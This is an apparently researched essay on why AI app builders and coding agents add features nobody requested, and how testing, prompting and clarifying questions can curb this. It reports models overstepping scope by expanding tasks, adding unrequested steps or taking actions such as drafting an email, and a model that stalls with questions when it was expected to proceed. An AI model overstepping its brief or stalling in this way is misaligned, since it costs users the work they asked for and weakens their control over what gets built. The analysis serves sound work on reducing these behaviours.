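*WebCoderBench* keeps both its requests and its scoring code private, partly for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the labels or the scores are right. Even private requests don't stay entirely secret when testers submit them to a commercial builder, because the company that runs the builder receives them.

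### Products that change

Two tests of the same product a month apart may be tests of different systems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in the spring of 2026 that made Claude Code worse for some users:

- **4 March to 7 April:** the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, was medium instead of high.
- **26 March to 10 April:** a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
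- **16 to 20 April:** a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100.

None of these affected the API, through which developers use the model directly. A tester who ran the bare model in February and Claude Code in late March could therefore have blamed the harness's usual design for a temporary fault. Someone who had used only Claude Code might instead have thought that the model itself had deteriorated.

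Careful testing did not immediately reveal the changes. Anthropic tested the new instruction for several weeks and found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. These changes concerned the quality of the work, and their effect on unrequested features is unknown.

Version numbers let readers rule out some of these problems. Anthropic had fixed all three faults by Claude Code 2.1.116, and the OverEager-Gen runs used 2.1.117, so the faults cannot explain the high rates in that study. Settings also matter, because coding agents sometimes use a second model for minor jobs. Qu and colleagues made Claude Code use the same model for everything in OverEager-Gen but kept each harness's default in SNARE, so two results for "Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code" may come from slightly different systems.

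Commercial app builders often disclose less than this. A tester can still detect some changes by repeating a few fixed requests at the start and end of the test. The tester can also alternate between the conditions, for example by running the tide screen and the berth-booking page in turn, so that a change to the builder halfway through affects both about equally.

### Reporting checklist

A test report should contain enough detail for someone else to check for these errors. The right-hand column shows what the harbour office might write, using invented results.

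| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact requests, with and without any stated limit | Login in 14 of 20 screens; 1 of 20 with "No accounts and no login" |
| How many requests need the feature, with separate rates | One needs a login (19 of 20 had it); one does not (14 of 20) |
| Additions, omissions and overrides, counted separately | Audited program: five unrequested features, one unmet requirement, no overrides |
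| Who judged the programs, and how the tester checked for bias | Two people who did not know which builder made the program; kappa 0.6 |
| Whether the requests were public before the test | Written for this test and unpublished |
| Dates, product and model versions, and settings | 1 to 3 December; model version, reasoning effort and starter project on file |
| Number of runs, including failures, and where to find the programs | 20 runs per request; all programs kept for later checks |

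## Reducing unrequested features

Users can influence the result only through their request and their answers to any questions. A company that makes an app builder also controls the starter project, the standing instructions and when the product stops to ask questions. For both, the main risk is that a change that keeps the login off the harbour screen will also remove something the office needed but did not mention.

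### Telling the model to do less

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding needless abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. It provides an instruction that developers can paste into their prompts, which tells the model to make only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary" and gives separate rules on features, comments, defensive code and abstractions.

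Those two conditions match the labels "requested" and "implied" in an audit. A model that applied them as carefully as a good reviewer could keep the harbour screen's clock and leave out the charts. But the model may misjudge what is necessary. If it treats a login as part of any web application, it will consider the login clearly necessary and add it anyway.

There is some evidence that such instructions work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that this newer model, when asked for an open-ended feature, delivers it "and sometimes more", such as a fix to nearby code or many test files. It suggests telling the model to mention these ideas in its summary instead of building them. Anthropic reports that this instruction substantially reduces unrequested additions, "with no measurable change in task success".

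It gives no figures and doesn't describe the test. The additions are changes to existing code, so preventing an unrequested login in a new application might be easier or harder. If "task success" means passing tests for the listed requirements, it wouldn't show whether something useful that nobody had listed was lost.

OpenAI (2025) gave similar advice for GPT-5.2, warning that the model might produce more than a minimal design called for and telling developers to forbid extra features explicitly. Its sample instruction also says to choose "the simplest valid interpretation" of anything ambiguous. For the short request, "Make a tide screen for our noticeboard", that might be a page that shows today's times and never changes to the next day. OpenAI's current guidance for GPT-6.2 is narrower and suggests telling the model to avoid unnecessary helper functions and to skip new tests unless there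 is a particular reason for them. Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives the more general advice to write clear and specific instructions.

Explaining why a feature is unwanted can work better than prohibiting it. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who doesn't want ellipses in a response. Writing "NEVER use ellipses" works less well than explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them, because the model can generalise from the explanation. The harbour office could similarly write, "The screen is behind a window and nobody can touch it." This gives the model a reason to leave out the login, the edit form and the settings page, whereas "no login" covers only the login. The explanation gives no reason to leave out the charts or the dark mode.

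The study by Luo and colleagues showed that facts are not always enough, so an office that strongly wants to keep a feature out should ban it explicitly and give the reason.

A tool maker can also remove material that suggests features to the model. The most direct step is to take the login out of the starter project. Another is to give the model specialised instructions only when it needs them. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes moving Claude Code's instructions for code review and verification into separate "skills", which the model opens when they are relevant. An app builder could do the same with its instructions for making logins, to keep them out of the prompt when the model starts on a noticeboard. Whether this would reduce the number of logins is untested, and the approach depends on the model opening the right file when someone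 does need accounts.

### Models that need opposite instructions

An instruction written for one model may be wrong for the next. In 2025, Anthropic told users of the Claude 4 models they might have to ask explicitly for the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier versions. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 then did more than users asked. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model takes prompts literally, particularly at lower effort settings, and "does not infer requests you didn't make". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* uses the same words.

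Unrequested additions remained a concern. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that Opus 5 can expand a task by adding unrequested steps or applying its own judgement about what the task should be. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes an instruction against unrequested tidying at higher effort and mentions occasional unrequested actions, such as drafting an email. Anthropic also lists "initiative and scope" among the differences between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5.

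These guides are a poor record of how models changed over time, because they describe behaviour that developers might want to adjust and don't all compare their models with the same predecessor. If a tendency appears in one guide but not the next, it may have disappeared, or Anthropic may have found something more important to write about. The guides are still good evidence that newer models don't steadily become more literal.

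The differences between models matter most for advice to ask for more features. Anthropic advises developers who want a full analytics dashboard to follow "Create an analytics dashboard" with a request for as many relevant features and interactions as possible. This advice appears in the guide for all current Claude models, not the one for Opus 4.8, but it suits a model that follows instructions literally. With a model that already expands its tasks, the same request could add many features nobody wants. If an app builder put it in the standing instructions, it would apply to every user, including the harbour office.

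Lowering the effort setting can also limit extras. Anthropic reports that at low and medium effort, Opus 4.8 does what the user asked and doesn't go beyond it. However, it may think too little about a moderately complex task. That might be acceptable for a harbour screen, but a tester should check the change at midnight as well as count the extras. Because the results depend heavily on the model, a tool maker should repeat both checks whenever it switches models.

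### From purple gradients to cream backgrounds

Banning one default visual style might lead a model to replace it with another. Users came to recognise generated websites by their purple gradients and by Inter, a common typeface. Anthropic responded with a sample instruction listing both as clichés to avoid. In the same instruction, Anthropic warns the model that it still tends to converge on other common choices, such as the typeface Space Grotesk.

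The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes a prompting playbook that helps designers get better frontend results* reports that OpenAI says GPT-5.4 tends to produce generic designs when it isn't given clear instructions. The article quotes OpenAI's sample prompt, which includes the line "No purple bias or dark mode bias".

Opus 4.8 has a different house style, which Anthropic describes as warm cream or off-white backgrounds, serif headings in typefaces such as Georgia, italics for emphasis, and terracotta or amber accents. Anthropic says this style suits a restaurant or a portfolio but not a dashboard or a healthcare application. Instructions such as "don't use cream" tend to shift the model to another fixed palette instead of producing variety.

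Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives cream a probability of 60%, dark blue 25%, green 10% and everything else 5%. Banning cream while leaving the others in the same proportions raises dark blue to 0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5%. A system that always takes the most likely option would then switch from cream every time to dark blue every time, so its output would follow the instruction but be just as uniform as before.

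Anthropic says two other approaches work reliably. One is to specify a concrete alternative. Its example specification, for an invented supplement brand's page, lists five exact colours, the roundness of the corners, the style of lettering and the order of the sections. The other is to have the model propose four visual directions, each with a background colour, an accent colour, a typeface and a one-line reason, and build only the one the user picks. Writing a specification takes time and some knowledge of design. Choosing among proposals requires less knowledge, but the user has to be present. A tool maker could instead draw design attributes at random from existing pages, as Triaridis and colleagues did.

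These claims are Anthropic's account of its own models, without published numbers. The Sonnet 5 guide repeats the claim about palettes almost word for word, including the supplement brand, so it may not be independent evidence. The Opus 4.8 guide still recommends a short version of the ban on Inter and purple gradients alongside the two better approaches, so Anthropic evidently thinks bans have some use. A tester could check these claims by generating 20 pages with no instruction, 20 with "don't use cream" and 20 with a specification, then recording each page's colours.

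This result doesn't apply directly to features, because an optional feature can be left out. Every page must have some background colour, so a model told not to use one colour has to choose another, but a harbour screen doesn't need a login. A ban should therefore work better on an optional feature than on a style. The model could still add a substitute, such as a PIN code or a hidden staff page, which a reviewer who searched only for a login form would miss.

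### Stopping to ask

Proposing four directions is an example of what Shin and colleagues call "productive friction", a deliberate interruption that makes the user consider a choice before accepting the model's default. They argue that most vibe-coding tools are designed to minimise any pause between the prompt and the finished page. The user sees a plausible result within moments and is tempted to settle for "good enough" because changing it takes effort.

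Their example is a website for a local café in São Paulo. A typical tool might immediately build a minimalist page in muted colours, like that of a fashionable coffee shop anywhere. Under their proposal, the tool would first show several contrasting mood boards, perhaps one with bright patterns and another based on the city's architecture, and ask which atmosphere the owner wanted. It would write the code after the owner chose.

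The proposal is based on an analysis of existing tools and worked examples, not a trial with users. The mood boards would presumably come from the same sort of model that produced the minimalist page, so they could offer the owner a choice among stereotypes of Brazil. Factual questions, such as whether customers will order through the site, don't have this problem, although which questions get asked still depends on the model.

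Some products already pause before they write code. Shin and colleagues tried six tools and found that Replit asked for a specification if the prompt was too short, while others showed a plan but gave the user little chance to change it. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads files and answers questions without changing anything, then writes a plan for the user to edit and approve. Anthropic says this adds overhead and recommends skipping it for small, clear tasks such as fixing a typo. If the harbour office were shown a plan that listed "staff login", it could read the plan in a few seconds and correct that one line. But the office would have to notice the line, and a user who accepts everything will probably accept the plan too.

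The clearest sign that questions can burden users is in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. It says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and that this can make it stop when the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. Much of the advice that follows is about making the model ask less, for example by having it complete the work already authorised before raising a question, so that the user has something concrete to approve.

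According to OpenAI, an application using GPT-6.2 can let the model ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. This reduces waiting but not the number of questions. It would suit the harbour screen, since the model could write the code that reads the tide file while the office decides whether staff need to correct the times.

Anthropic similarly recommends that Fable 5.1 make routine decisions itself and ask only when different readings of the request "would lead to materially different work". Anthropic also warns that a separate instruction telling the model that it is working alone and can't expect answers may make it less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. If a tool maker adds that instruction to finish long jobs overnight, the model may therefore guess more often.

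None of these guides reports how much the questions improve the software. The study by Onagh and Nayebi gives some idea of how much clearer information might help. The most detailed written requirements roughly halved the failures, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The people in that study worked out the details themselves. If a model asks the questions, the user does less of that work, but the result depends on whether the model asks about the right things.

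An experiment to test whether a model's questions reduce unrequested features would need at least three groups. One would get the program immediately, another would answer the model's questions first, and a third would answer the same number of questions about irrelevant details. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the answers helped or the pause made people think. The researchers should count unrequested features, missing features, the minutes each person spent, and how many people abandoned the task.

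Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes the gap between a prompt and the real situation as "unknowns", which the model fills with its best guess of what the user wants. Longer jobs are likely to involve more unknowns. Even a builder that interviews the user well at the start will have to guess about problems that appear later, so it should list those guesses when it finishes.

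### What a literal system may leave out

A model that never adds anything can fail a user who doesn't know what to request. In code review, for example, Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 may find minor bugs but not mention them if a developer tells it to report only serious problems. This typically raises precision but can lower recall. Earlier models followed the instruction less faithfully, so they would have reported more of the bugs to a developer who had worded it carelessly.

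Applications have the same problem with security. Suppose the harbour office asks for a berth-booking page where "each skipper sees only their own bookings". The program must check on the server that the bookings belong to the person requesting them. If it only hides the other bookings on the page, a skipper may be able to change a number in the web address and read someone else's. A clerk who clicked through the program would not notice this flaw.

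That check is clearly an implied feature, but a limit on password guesses is less obvious. The request doesn't mention attackers, the page works in a demonstration without one, and the clerk may never have heard of such a limit. A strict reviewer might label it unrequested, but leaving it out could expose every skipper's account.

A missing safeguard can also cost the user money. One of the online sources that Shin and colleagues collected mentions people who connected a vibe-coded feature to a paid service with no billing limit and ran up thousands of dollars in charges. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't show how often this happens. But an experienced developer would add a billing limit without being asked, while a novice may not learn about the need for one until after being charged.

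Anthropic's instructions for limiting scope, in the version for Fable 5, tell the model not to write checks for situations that can't happen, but to keep checking data that enters from outside, such as user input. The harbour's tide file also comes from outside, so the model should keep a check for a damaged file. However, the instructions do not mention files, and a model could assume that a file supplied by the office will always be intact. A tool maker could add files to the examples of outside data and state separately that the rule against extra features does not apply to protection for passwords, private records or payments.

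One sample prompt in OpenAI's advice for GPT-6 Astra tells the model not to introduce unsolicited warnings, approval steps or safety checklists because of a "hypothetical risk". In context, the instruction covers how the model deals with the user while it works. A model might also apply it to the program it is writing, for example by leaving out a confirmation before a skipper deletes a booking. Saying that the instruction applies only to the conversation with the user would remove the ambiguity.

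Adding unrequested features can also make software less safe. A login on the tide screen creates a store of passwords that somebody has to protect, on a machine that previously held only tide times. The safest tide screen probably has no accounts, while the safest booking page has accounts with several protections that the office never requested. A useful security test would therefore compare the two requests, much as D does for logins, and count both the missing protections and the risks that unnecessary features introduce.

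### When to build, ask or leave out

The choice depends on how likely the user is to need the feature and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the user needs it, u the harm if the program has it unnecessarily, and m the harm if it is missing when needed. The expected harm is then

build: (1 − p) × u

leave out: p × m

Asking has a cost as well, which we can call q. Users also sometimes answer wrongly, particularly when they don't understand the question. If w is the probability of a wrong answer, the expected harm of asking is

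ask: q + w × [p × m + (1 − p) × u]

The system should choose whichever of the three is lowest. The next table applies this rule to four cases, with invented numbers. Each question has a penalty of 0.3. The chance of a wrong answer is 5% in the first three cases and 30% in the last, because an office clerk is less likely to know whether a booking page needs a limit on password guesses.

| Feature and request | p | u | m | Build | Ask | Leave out | Choice |
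|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login, short tide-screen request | 54% | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.54 | Ask |
| Login, full tide-screen request | 5% | 2 | 1 | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Leave out |
| Edit form, full tide-screen request | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.60 | Ask |
| Limit on password guesses, berth-booking page | 50% | 0.5 | 20 | 0.25 | 3.38 | 10.00 | Build |

In the last row, which matters most for novices, the system is completely uncertain whether the office needs the limit. It should still build the limit and mention it in the summary instead of asking, because a wrong "no" from the user would do far more harm than an unnecessary limit.

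Asking about each feature separately can take many questions, so it helps to find one that settles several. "Will staff change anything on the screen itself?" would settle whether the office needs an edit form and, in most cases, a login. If the office can't answer, the system can leave both out and mention this in its response, since they are easy to add later. It should be more cautious about leaving out features that are hard to add once the program holds real data.

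In words, the rule for a system is roughly this:

- Build what the user requested, what the purpose requires, and inexpensive protection against serious harm.
- Ask when the answer would change the program and the user is likely to know it.
- Leave out everything else, and list the best ideas as suggestions at the end.

If the user has ruled a feature out, the model should leave it out without calculating anything. If leaving it out would create a real danger, the model can explain the concern in a sentence or two. Anthropic recommends that the model then respect the decision if the user confirms it.

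The rule works only if the estimate of p is accurate. A model that matches templates might put the chance that the harbour office needs a login at 95%, because most web applications have one. With the harms in the table, building the login would then have an expected harm of 0.10, compared with 0.35 for asking, so a model applying the rule would add the login without asking. A tool maker can catch this error only by running some requests that need the feature and some that don't, and comparing how often the model adds it in each case.
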